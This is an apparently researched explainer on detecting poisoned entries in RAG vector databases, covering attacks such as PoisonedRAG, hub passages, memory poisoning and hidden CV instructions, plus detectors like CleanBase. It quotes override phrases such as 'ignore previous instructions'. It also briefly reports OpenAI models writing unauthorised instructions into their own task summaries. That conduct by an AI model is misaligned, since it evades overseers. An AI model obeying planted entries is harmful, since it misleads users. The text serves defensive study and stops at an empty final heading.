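# Detecting Poisoned Entries in Vector Databases: Similarity Anomalies and Provenance Records

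## How a vector database is searched and how poisoned entries get in

A vector database stores texts so that software can search them by meaning instead of exact wording. It keeps each text with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Organisations use these databases mostly to give language models information they did not learn in training, such as this week's news, a company's refund rules or a customer's past requests. In the usual design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches a few texts from the database for each query and a language model uses them to answer.

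RAG makes a system's answers depend on whoever wrote the texts it retrieves. Someone who can add to the database can plant a false or harmful passage, which the system may later retrieve and present to a user as fact. An entry is a stored piece of text with its embedding and its metadata (labels such as source, date and access rights). A poisoned entry is one that somebody planted or altered so that the system retrieves it and gives a wrong or harmful answer. The two main ways to find such entries are to look for unusual patterns of similarity among the embeddings and to keep records of who inserted what and when. How well either works depends on how the system normally gets from a document to an answer.

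### From document to answer

Software first splits documents into chunks, often about a paragraph long, because a hundred-page handbook is too long to give a model with every question, and a single embedding of the whole handbook would blur its topics together. An embedding model, a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, converts each chunk into a list of fixed length, for example 768 numbers, which a person can't interpret individually. The database stores the chunk's text, embedding and metadata together as one entry.

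When a user asks something, the system embeds the question too, compares the result with the stored embeddings and takes the k entries with the highest scores, where k is a setting that the operator chooses. For a question $Q$ and an entry with text $T_i$, the score is

$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and for stored texts (often the same model), and Sim is a measure of closeness. An exact search computes this score for every entry. Large databases usually use an approximate index, which is faster because it examines only a promising part of the collection, but it occasionally misses a good match. Finally, a program combines the k texts and the question into one prompt, from which the language model generates its answer.

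The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity: the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. Embeddings of two numbers are enough to see it work. Take a question at (3, 4) and an entry at (4, 3). The dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each vector has length 5, so

$$\cos = \frac{24}{5 \times 5} = 0.96$$

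Another entry at (4, −3) has a dot product of 12 − 12 = 0 with the question, so the retriever treats it as irrelevant. If the entry at (4, 3) moves to (8, 6), its direction stays the same, so its cosine similarity with the question stays at 0.96, but the raw dot product doubles to 48. Some retrievers rank by the dot product, and in those a longer embedding can also raise an entry's rank.

The search ranks entries by similarity, regardless of whether they are true or come from an authoritative source. A false sentence about refund deadlines is about as close to a question on refund deadlines as a true one, and it can be closer if its author borrows the question's wording. The ranking also has no minimum score, so with k set to 1, the retriever returns the closest entry even when every entry in the database is a poor match.

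In August 2026, Eric (2026) tested this in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a Chinese-language article on vector database security, by writing three fictional refund policies and asking how many days a customer has to request a refund. The genuine policy (30 days) scored 0.716. An unapproved policy (180 days), which echoed the wording of the question, scored 0.783 and took the only place in the prompt. A policy belonging to a different customer of the same service (365 days) scored higher still, at 0.805. Restricting the search to the right customer's entries excluded the 365-day policy but not the 180-day one, which already carried that customer's label. People often confuse controlling which entries a user may see with checking that those entries are true, and the test shows that an entry can satisfy the access rules and still be false. Three documents are too few to estimate a success rate, and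 Eric does not give one.

### The two conditions for a successful poison

A poisoned text must score well enough to get into the prompt and then change the model's answer, and much attack research concerns how to do both at once. The usual starting point is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which assumes an attacker with very little access. The attacker picks a question and a false answer and can insert a few texts, but cannot see the database or query the language model.

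Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k for the target question, and the generation condition is that a model with the text in its prompt gives the attacker's answer. A bare copy of the question meets only the first, because it ranks extremely well but contains no falsehood. So they built each text from two parts. For the payload, they asked GPT-4 to write a passage of about 30 words that would lead a model to the chosen answer, tested it, and tried again if it failed. This took between one and three attempts on average. They then pasted the target question in front of the payload. If the target question asks for the name of OpenAI's chief executive and the false answer is Tim Cook, the planted text is that question followed by a short, plausible news item about Cook leaving Apple for OpenAI. An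 attacker who has the retriever's parameters can also tune the opening words to raise the similarity score.

They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, in three databases. The retriever fetched five texts at a time. They also tested the parts separately. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of target questions that received the attacker's answer, and the bracketed figure is the share of the five retrieved texts that were poisoned. The language model was Google's PaLM 2.

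| Database | Benign entries | Question alone | False passage alone | Question plus false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 3% (100%) | 69% (48%) | 97% (96%) |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 6% (99% or more) | 100% (99%) | 99% (99% or more) |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 2% (99% or more) | 57% (36%) | 91% (89%) |

The texts in the question-only column filled the prompt but changed almost nothing, which shows that retrieval alone is not enough for the attack to succeed. The column for the false passage alone matters more to anyone building a detector. Ordinary false paragraphs, with no pasted question and no tuning, still succeeded on more than half of the targets, and on all of them in HotpotQA. A pasted question is easy to search for, but the attack still works on many targets without one.

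The success rate of over 90% in databases of millions of texts should be read with care, because the attack planted five texts and the prompt had five places, which left almost no room for a correct text. The experiment therefore came close to testing whether a model will repeat the only evidence it has. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that poisoning attacks become much less effective on expanded datasets, where more correct texts can fill those places. The models in the 2024 experiments are also several generations old. *PoisonedRAG* established that a large database offers no protection by itself, but how often such an attack works against a given system depends heavily on how many correct texts could be retrieved instead.

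### Four forms of poison

Poisoned entries do not all look alike, and a method that finds one form can be blind to another.

Zou and colleagues used groups of texts aimed at one question. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that attackers do this because several texts pushing the same answer take up several places in the prompt and steer the model together. The drawback for the attacker is that the texts resemble each other, since they share a question and a false answer.

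A hub is an entry that appears among the top results for an unusually large share of queries. An attacker who cannot predict the exact question may want one text that is retrieved for hundreds of questions. Early versions were strings of random characters, tuned until their embeddings lay close to those of many questions. When Zou and colleagues tested that method, the strings filled 97% or more of the prompt but produced the attacker's answer at most 3% of the time, because they contained no meaningful message. Jin and colleagues point to a later attack, GASLITEing, which optimises passages to cover several target questions. Hubs leave a trace in the query results that a group of entries aimed at one question does not.

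Attacks that plant a single text lose the advantage of numbers. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced one such attack, AuthChain, which works even on questions whose answers require combining several facts. Its text has to be persuasive enough to override both the correct documents in the prompt and what the model learned in training. Because the attack adds no near-copies of the text, a search for suspiciously similar entries has nothing to compare it with.

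The simplest poisoned entry is a false statement in agent memory, the persistent store where an AI agent writes notes that it retrieves in later sessions. It can be one ordinary sentence, such as a claim that a certain website is a reliable source on investments. A personal memory holds far fewer entries than an encyclopaedia, so few other entries compete with the false one, and it needs no special wording to be relevant when the topic comes up. The delay between planting the statement and its retrieval makes the attack harder to investigate. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that a false fact planted once may come back weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

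### Who can write to the database

Attackers rarely need to break into a vector database to poison it. If the database draws on the public web, anyone who can publish a page or edit Wikipedia can add text to it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and the attack they describe needs only a few short texts for each question it targets.

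Poisoned entries can get in through a company's shared drive, where employees with legitimate write access can plant any document they like. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes an attack on workplace assistants named ConfusedPilot, which requires only that the assistant index the attacker's document. Outsiders can reach the same index through anything that staff file on their behalf. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains white text on a white background telling the screening system to recommend the candidate. The recruiter can't see the hidden text, but the software extracts it and stores it with the rest of the CV.

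Agents also write entries. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that, during training, some of its models put unauthorised instructions into the summaries that let a long task continue after the model's context is reset. OpenAI found 27 such cases in one training run. Those summaries were not entries in a vector database, but the same can happen wherever one agent stores notes and another retrieves them, so a bad entry need not be written by a human.

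Metadata offers limited reassurance because some of it reaches the model as text. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes a technique in which the attacker hides a counterfeit document inside an ordinary entry. The counterfeit can have its own title, author and creation date. The database holds one entry, but the model treats part of its text as a separate search result. Because the counterfeit has no entry of its own, nobody can delete it directly.

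### Attempts outside the laboratory

Advertisers already do this. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to write promotional statements into the memory of AI assistants. The companies put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a prewritten prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the place to go on some subject. A few prompts inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate such buttons.

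These were attempts, and Microsoft gives no overall success rate. Their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in multiple cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Assistants also store memories differently, so not every case would have ended in a vector database. Two details still apply to vector databases. The planted statements were short, readable and unoptimised, so they are among the hardest to detect from their embeddings. The request also reached the assistant through the user's own click, so the victim would appear as the author in a log that recorded only the account behind each memory.

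OWASP's current list for language-model applications includes this threat under LLM09:2026, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and its list for agents includes it under ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026) explains the agent entry. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the corresponding techniques as AML.T0070, described in MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, and AML.T0080, which covers the poisoning of agent memory.

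### How researchers score attacks and detectors

Nearly every experiment on the subject uses three rates. The false positive rate is the share of benign entries that a detector flags as poisoned. The false negative rate is the share of poisoned entries that it misses. The attack success rate is the share of targeted queries that receive the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. Checking the replies by hand changed the success rates by at most five percentage points for the version of the attack with the pasted question.

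The false positive rate, the false negative rate and the attack success rate do not rise and fall together, as a calculation on the Natural Questions database shows. Suppose it contains 500 poisoned entries, five for each of 100 questions, among its 2,681,468 benign ones. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags about 26,800 benign entries, more than fifty for every poisoned entry. With a false negative rate of 20%, it misses 100 poisoned entries. Those could be all five entries for twenty of the questions, which leaves the other eighty clean, or one entry for each question, which leaves every question with a poisoned entry in the database. In the second case, the attack success rate depends on how persuasive a single text can be.

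Defenders can intervene at different points on the path from document to answer, and they disagree about which is best. Some audit similarity across the whole database before any query arrives, looking for entries that are too alike or that match too many unrelated questions. Others wait for a query and inspect only the few texts the retriever selects. Others judge entries by their origin and give little weight to how they look. Still others start with a wrong answer that a user has reported and trace it back to the entries that caused it.

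## Similarity audits: groups of entries that are too alike

An operator can search the whole database for poisoned entries before the first query arrives, so the search doesn't make users wait longer for answers. It also needs no access to the retriever or the language model, so a company that only sells ready-made databases can run it. Once the operator deletes a poisoned entry, that entry can't reach any prompt, however persuasive its text is.

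Similarity audits can work because several texts that push the same false answer to the same question, like the five that Zou and colleagues planted, will almost inevitably resemble one another. An attacker can plant fewer texts or make them less alike, but Jin and colleagues found that either change usually makes the attack less successful.

### Checks for single entries that stand out

The earliest audits checked entries individually for odd embeddings rather than comparing suspects with each other, and the first oddity they used was length. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tuned 50 nonsense passages until at least one of them appeared in the top 20 results for 99.4% of the test questions in Natural Questions. Their retriever, Contriever, ranked by dot product, so longer embeddings could score higher. No passage's embedding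 can point towards thousands of different questions at once, so the tuning raised the scores by making the embeddings very long. When Zhong and colleagues shortened every embedding that exceeded a fixed length, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. Top-20 accuracy for ordinary search fell slightly, from 56.7% to 53.4%.

The long embeddings were a by-product of that attack, and they don't help an attacker when a database ranks by cosine similarity. Zhong and colleagues warned that poison aimed at a narrower set of questions might be harder to detect by length. In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), the length filter failed on the ungrammatical passages because their embedding lengths were hard to distinguish from those of clean passages.

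Unnatural wording also gave away the nonsense passages in 2023. GPT-2, an early language model, separated them from Wikipedia text almost perfectly because it assigned their word sequences very low probabilities. Poisoned text written by a language model doesn't have this flaw. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO for the same kind of test against PoisonedRAG, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the planted texts read more naturally than the genuine ones.

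Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, tried the length check on medical databases. They appended planted content to medical questions, much as PoisonedRAG does, and ran 225 combinations of database, retriever, question set and planted content. With the retrievers MedCPT and Specter, the length check caught fewer than half of the poisoned texts. With Contriever it caught over 95%, probably because Contriever gives longer texts longer embeddings and the poisoned texts differed in length from the genuine ones. If so, the check was measuring text length, which an attacker can easily adjust.

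Their analysis of why the attack works led them to a better check. When someone appends unrelated text to a question, the embedding moves mostly at right angles to the question's embedding, so its dot product with the question barely changes. With Contriever, the five closest genuine textbook passages were at about 70 degrees to the question, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.34. A poisoned text is therefore much closer to the question than genuine documents are, and it differs from them in a direction in which they rarely vary. Plain distance doesn't reveal this, because it counts every direction equally.

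Xian and colleagues therefore measured distance relative to how much clean documents vary in each direction. They start from an anchor set, a collection of documents known to be clean, and score a new text with embedding $x$ as

$$s(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma_\beta^{-1}\,(x-\mu),\qquad \Sigma_\beta=(1-\beta)\,S+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the anchor embeddings, $S$ is their covariance matrix (a table of how much they vary in each of the $d$ dimensions and how the dimensions vary together), $\mathrm{Tr}(S)$ is the sum of its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix. The setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, keeps the calculation stable when there are many dimensions. For example, suppose the clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.3 in one direction and 0.05 in another, and ignore $\beta$. A text 0.2 from the average in the first direction scores (0.2/0.3)²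 ≈ 0.4, while one the same distance away in the second direction scores (0.2/0.05)² = 16.

This check caught over 98% of the poisoned texts with MedCPT and Specter, and over 95% of those from PoisonedRAG itself. But the operator must decide in advance which questions to protect and must already hold clean documents for them, which is feasible for a hospital's reference library but much less so for an index of the open web. Xian and colleagues also set the detection threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean scores, so about 5% of the anchor documents would be flagged too. Four of their five kinds of planted content, including a student's contact details, had little to do with medicine, which makes them easier to separate from medical text than a subtly wrong dosage would be.

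### How the subject of the database affects detection

Measuring each entry's distance from the centre of the whole database requires no anchor set, but Thornton (2026) found in *Semantic Chameleon* that it works poorly. The attack plants texts in pairs. One text is mostly legitimate and links an ordinary topic to a dangerous one, and the other carries the harmful instructions. Thornton planted these pairs in two databases, one of 96,561 Wikipedia articles from the FEVER collection and one of 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned texts that a check catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

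| Check | FEVER (Wikipedia) | Security Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the database | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Texts that keep appearing together in results | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval for sensitive queries compared with harmless ones | 0.632 | 0.171 |

A check that scored 0.014 and caught every poisoned text would flag about 140 entries for each poisoned one. Thornton attributes the gap between the columns to vocabulary. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopaedia but are everyday terms on a security site. The check that compared sensitive with harmless queries did best on both databases, probably because it depends on which queries return an entry and much less on the entry's wording. Thornton calls these results exploratory, and with only nine attacks per database the exact scores mean little. Still, the pattern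 suggests that a detector tested on Wikipedia may do worse on a specialist collection, where an attacker's vocabulary blends in.

Thornton prefers to change the search itself. On Security Stack Exchange, both planted texts reached the top five results in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) when the search used embeddings alone. When Thornton added a conventional keyword score, this happened in none. But when the attacker also tuned the texts for keywords, both were retrieved in all 25 trials. In 20% to 44% of those trials, depending on how the scores were mixed, the texts also stayed out of the results for most harmless queries. By that stricter measure, the original attack on embedding search succeeded only 6% of the time. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later trials used a sample of 2,000 documents, but they give little reason to rely on keyword scoring as the only defense. PoisonedRAG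 pastes the whole target question into each text, so its texts match the question's keywords without extra tuning.

A search for entries far from the centre also misses poison placed very near it. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that almost no ordinary entries lie that close to the centre, so poison placed there is unusual for being too central.

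### How CleanBase finds groups

These checks judge entries one at a time, except for the search for texts that keep appearing together in results. A fluent false paragraph of ordinary length can pass most of these checks if the database already covers its topic. CleanBase, which Jin and colleagues published in May 2026, compares entries with one another.

Deleting exact duplicates, the simplest form of comparison, doesn't stop PoisonedRAG, because a language model writes each of the attack's texts separately and no two are identical. Mohanty and colleagues note that removing exact copies left the attack's success rate unchanged. An audit therefore has to compare meanings, which it can do using the embeddings. When Jin and colleagues planted five PoisonedRAG texts for each of 100 questions in Natural Questions, the texts for any one question formed a tight cluster with consistently high similarities.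 Similarities between randomly chosen pairs of genuine documents varied more widely, roughly in a bell curve. Some attacks leave a less obvious pattern. The 588 one-sided texts in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) were only slightly more alike than human-written ones, with a median similarity to the nearest neighbour of 0.798 against 0.772.

CleanBase works in three steps. It first finds each entry's k most similar entries by cosine similarity (k is 10 by default) and links two entries if either is on the other's list. This produces a nearest-neighbour graph in which each link has a similarity score. Five poisoned texts for the same question would normally appear on each other's lists, since each list has room for ten entries and there are only four other poisoned texts to include.

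The graph still contains far too many links, because every entry has nearest neighbours, even if they aren't especially near. So the second step removes all but the strongest. CleanBase takes a random half of the links, calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores, and sets a cut-off at

$$\tau=\mu+z\sigma$$

It keeps only the links whose scores exceed the cut-off. With the default z of 2.5, about 0.6% of the links would remain if the scores followed a bell curve exactly.

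In the third step, CleanBase searches what is left for cliques, groups of at least three entries in which every entry is linked to every other. It flags every member of a clique, and the operator removes the flagged entries.

Suppose the links in a company's database have a mean score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06. With z = 2.5, the cut-off is 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.06 = 0.85. Entries A, B and C are planted texts about the refund deadline. D and E are the 2025 and 2026 editions of the travel-expenses policy, and F is a form for claiming mileage.

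| Pair | Similarity | Link survives? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.91 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.88 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.87 | Yes |
| D and E | 0.93 | Yes |
| D and F | 0.80 | No |
| E and F | 0.78 | No |

CleanBase flags A, B and C because all three links between them survive. It does not flag D and E, even though they are more alike than any two of the planted texts, because no third entry has a strong link to both. The rule relies on the assumption that genuine near-copies tend to come in pairs and planted ones in larger groups. If the company adds a 2027 edition of the travel policy that is just as close to the other two, CleanBase will produce false positives by flagging all three editions.

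The cut-off is relative to the database, so even a database with no poison will have some links that are stronger than the rest. If some of those form triangles, CleanBase will flag genuine entries. The cut-off can also rise too far where most entries are near-copies, as in an archive of standard forms. With a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.04, it would be 1.02. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so no link would pass the cut-off and CleanBase would flag nothing.

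### What the error bounds assume

Jin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on each error rate. For both bounds, they assume that each pair's similarity score is drawn independently from one of two fixed distributions, one for pairs of poisoned texts with the same target and one for all other pairs. They also assume a stricter graph, which links two entries only if each is on the other's list, whereas CleanBase by default links them if either is on the other's list. The bound on the false negative rate also requires at least three poisoned texts for each target, since fewer can't form a clique.

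Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions, because similarity scores constrain one another. If one entry has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each of two others, those two must have a similarity of at least about 0.80 with each other. Triangles among genuine entries are therefore likely to be more common than independent draws would produce, and the real false positive rate could exceed the bound. The same dependence helps the defender find poisoned texts, because two texts that both closely resemble a third will probably resemble each other too.

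The false positive bound also depends on the size of the database. With k = 10 and the Natural Questions figures, the bound is below 100% only if the average entry has fewer than about five unrelated entries above the cut-off. Jin and colleagues suggest that z = 2.5 would keep the chance of an unrelated pair exceeding the cut-off below 1%. But in a database of 2.68 million entries, a 1% chance would give the average entry about 26,800 unrelated entries above the cut-off, which puts the bound far above 100% and makes it useless. The true chance is probably much smaller, since unrelated entries are far less alike than the nearest neighbours used to set the cut-off. Still, CleanBase users can't get a guaranteed error rate from the theorem without first measuring that chance.

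Suppose the similarity between two poisoned texts for the same question exceeds the cut-off 90% of the time. If the pairs are independent, all three pairs in a given trio exceed it with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the false negative bound can't be lower than 27%. The actual rate may be much lower. If there are four other poisoned texts for the same question, a text belongs to six possible trios and is detected if all three pairs in any one of them exceed the cut-off.

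### Results on six databases

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase against nine attacks on six databases, ranging from 5,183 scientific abstracts to 5.4 million Wikipedia passages. Five attacks plant plain instructions, such as a sentence telling the model to give a certain answer whenever someone asks a certain question. The other four target RAG specifically. Two are versions of PoisonedRAG: the black-box version pastes the question into the passage, and the white-box version tunes the passage's opening words. The other two are GASLITEing and Phantom, whose passages are meant to be retrieved when a query contains a trigger the attacker chose.

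For comparison, they ran two existing detectors, PromptGuard and DataSentinel. Both check each entry on its own, using language models trained to recognise injected instructions. The table gives the false negative rates of all three methods.

| Attack | CleanBase, average | CleanBase, worst database | PromptGuard, average | DataSentinel, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Attack (bare instruction) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
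| Context Ignoring ("ignore previous instructions") | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 30.6% |
| Fake Completion ("task complete", then a new task) | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 25.8% |
| Combined Attack (ignoring plus completion) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Mixed Attack (random choice of the last three) | 2.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5.7% | 13.0% | 35.6% | 98.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 34.2% | 72.6% | 44.8% | 97.2% |
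| GASLITEing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 52.0% |
| Phantom | 16.5% | 34.4% | 29.4% | 99.2% |

CleanBase's false positive rate averaged about 1.9%. PromptGuard caught nearly all of the plain instructions, but it also flagged 27.9% of benign entries, which would ruin most databases. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4% of benign entries but missed almost everything from PoisonedRAG and Phantom. Both detectors were weak on PoisonedRAG because its texts state a falsehood and contain no instruction to recognise. CleanBase doesn't need an instruction, which is a good reason to examine entries together. However, its false positive rate varied by database. It was at most 1% on the scientific abstracts but 4% on HotpotQA, where it wrongly flagged roughly 209,000 entries.

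CleanBase misses more planted texts when they are less alike. Pasting the same question into five texts pulls their embeddings together, and CleanBase missed only 5.7% of those. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG tunes each text towards the question separately, which does nothing to make the texts resemble each other. CleanBase missed 34.2% of these on average and 72.6% in Natural Questions, a large database, even though the attackers weren't trying to evade a similarity audit.

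On HotpotQA, removing the flagged entries cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 97% to 6%, and the share of retrieved texts that were poisoned fell from 99.8% to 1.0%. Poisoned texts probably didn't cause all of the remaining 6%. After CleanBase removed the Naive Attack's texts from the same database, no poisoned text was retrieved, yet 3% of the answers still matched the attacker's. Language models sometimes give that wrong answer without seeing any poisoned text, and the scoring counts it as a success.

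Cleaning did much less against the white-box version in Natural Questions, where the attack success rate fell only from 91% to 73%. CleanBase removed more than a quarter of the poisoned texts, but the attacker had planted so many that the rest still filled 70.6% of the places in the prompts.

### Which parts of the method matter

Jin and colleagues removed or replaced parts of CleanBase to see what each contributes. Without the cut-off, it flagged 99.5% of benign entries in Natural Questions and 99.7% in FiQA, a database of 57,638 financial texts. Almost every entry in a nearest-neighbour graph belongs to a triangle, meaning it has two neighbours that are also neighbours of each other, so triangles alone don't indicate an attack. The cut-off separates poisoned entries from benign ones that overlap because they cover the same subject.

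The nearest-neighbour lists also matter. When Jin and colleagues skipped them and linked any two entries whose similarity was far above that of random pairs, the method flagged about a quarter of the benign entries in FiQA. In Natural Questions, that graph had 2.34 billion links, too many to search for cliques in a reasonable time. The stricter graph from the proofs, which links two entries only if each lists the other, lowered the average false positive rate from 1.9% to 1.5% but raised the average false negative rate from 6.6% to 13.4%. For Phantom, the false negative rate rose from 16.5% to 44.6%.

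They also tried replacing cliques with the densest part of the graph, which doesn't require every pair of texts in a group to be linked. The false positive rate on Natural Questions stayed at 1.8%, but the share of black-box PoisonedRAG texts that the method missed rose from 9.6% to 16.6%. A few planted texts add little to the average density of a large graph, so this approach can overlook a small group that a search for cliques would find.

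Changing either numerical setting, k or z, lowers one error rate but raises the other. In tests on FiQA, a larger k made both poisoned and benign texts more likely to be linked, so the false negative rate fell and the false positive rate rose. Raising z had the opposite effect.

The choice of embedding model made a far larger difference. An audit can use a different model from the one that serves queries, and Jin and colleagues tried three models and three similarity measures. The table shows the share of black-box PoisonedRAG texts that CleanBase missed. The first three rows use cosine similarity, and the last two use the Contriever-msmarco model.

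| Embedding model or measure | Missed in Natural Questions | Missed in FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever-msmarco (default) | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Contriever | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| ANCE | 92.6% | 25.8% |
| Euclidean distance | 31.6% | 2.0% |
| Dot product | 91.4% | 86.2% |

The poisoned texts and the database were the same throughout each column. With ANCE, an audit of Natural Questions would have missed 92.6% of the poisoned texts while flagging only 0.6% of benign entries, so the operator might have mistaken a short list of suspects for good news. The dot product fails because it mixes the length of an embedding with its direction, and two texts that say the same thing can have embeddings of different lengths. Operators can easily avoid this problem by using cosine similarity. Choosing a model is harder, because the plain Contriever model missed nothing in FiQA but 41.6% in Natural Questions, so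 a good result on one database doesn't carry over to another. Operators can measure the miss rate on their own data by planting several groups of harmless test texts in a copy of the database and counting how many the audit flags.

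## Similarity audits: entries that match unrelated queries

A search for cliques needs at least three similar entries, so it can't find a single planted hub, an entry that matches many unrelated queries. To find one, an operator can run thousands of sample queries against the database and count how often each entry appears in the results. An entry about refund deadlines should appear for questions about refunds. If it also appears for questions about parking permits and printer repairs, somebody may have designed it to, although hubs also occur in databases that nobody has attacked.

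### Why ordinary databases contain hubs

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, traced natural hubs to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They generated 10,000 random points and listed the five nearest neighbours of each, so the average point appeared on five lists. In three dimensions, no point appeared on more than about a dozen. In 100 dimensions, some points appeared on more than a hundred lists and others on hardly any. The points on the most lists were those nearest the centre of the data. The correlation between a point's distance from the centre and the number of lists it appeared on was −0.02 in three dimensions and −0.87 in 100.

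Points near the centre of the data are more likely to be the nearest neighbours of many others when there are more dimensions. Suppose every coordinate comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In three dimensions, two random points are about 2.3 apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. A point at the exact centre is only slightly closer to the others, at about 1.6, and most points have some neighbour much closer than that. In 100 dimensions, two random points are about 14.1 apart on average, and the standard deviation is still about 1. The central point is about 10 from the others, four standard deviations closer than a typical pair, so it is the nearest neighbour of almost every point. Real points are rarely at the exact centre, but those a little closer to it than others have part of the same advantage.

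*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) applies the same geometry to RAG. As the number of dimensions *d* grows, the spread of distances relative to their average shrinks roughly as 1/√*d*. The top two results then have nearly equal scores, so a small change in the query can swap them.

Random points overstate the effect because text embeddings vary more in some dimensions than in others. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs depended more on how many dimensions the data effectively used than on how many numbers each embedding contained. Real data also forms clusters, and most hubs were near the centre of their own cluster.

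The effect can still be large with real text. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test on 100,000 MS MARCO passages with 6,980 queries and ten results per query. With one variant of the embedding model, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in the results. Many could not have appeared, since there were only 69,800 results in total, but roughly 2,550 passages accounted for all of those results, an average of 27 each.

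### How an attacker makes a hub

Current work on planted hubs starts from *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (December 2024), in which Zhang, Suya and colleagues attacked systems that find images from written captions. They embedded 100 captions of the kind users might type, scaled the embeddings to the same length and averaged them. Then they picked an arbitrary image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 small steps to move its embedding towards that average. No pixel value could change by more than 16 on a scale of 255, so the image kept its original subject.

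They added one such image to a database of 5,000 and searched it with 25,000 captions. The planted image ranked first for 21,136 of them, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

The similarity scores explain the size of the gap. Genuine images had an average cosine similarity of 0.311 with their own captions. The planted image scored 0.392 with captions in general, so it was closer to a typical caption than the correct image was. Images and captions form separate groups in the embedding space, so even a correct match is fairly distant.

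That advantage mostly disappears when queries and entries are of the same kind. In image-to-image searches, the planted hub ranked first for 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model. In the most resistant case, it ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. The figure of 21,000 is therefore little help in predicting how well a planted hub would do in a text database.

Text is also harder to adjust than pixels, because an attacker has to swap whole words or word fragments. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) used a program to make such swaps so that the texts' embeddings would imitate ideal hub embeddings. The embeddings came fairly close (0.86, where 1 is a perfect match), but the texts weren't fluent.

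An attacker who can supply the embeddings as well as the texts doesn't need to write anything unusual. Public platforms offer datasets with ready-made embeddings, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could publish one whose embeddings are unrelated to their texts. They divided databases into more than 3,000 clusters and planted embeddings at the cluster centres, increasing the number of entries by 1%. In HotpotQA, at least one planted entry then appeared in the top ten results for over 90% of queries. That 1% was about 52,000 entries, far more than the single image Zhang and colleagues used. Re-embedding all the texts with a new model removes the planted embeddings, but Li and colleagues consider that too expensive to do often.

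A hub can also cover a single topic. Zhang and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 clusters and aimed each image at one cluster. These images ranked first for all the captions in the target cluster and for 8.6% of the others. An existing correction for natural hubs lowers the scores of items that match too many typical queries. It cut the general hub's share of first places from 85.1% to zero, although that hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions. The topic hubs still ranked first for 95.3% of their target captions.

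### Counting appearances with Cisco's detector

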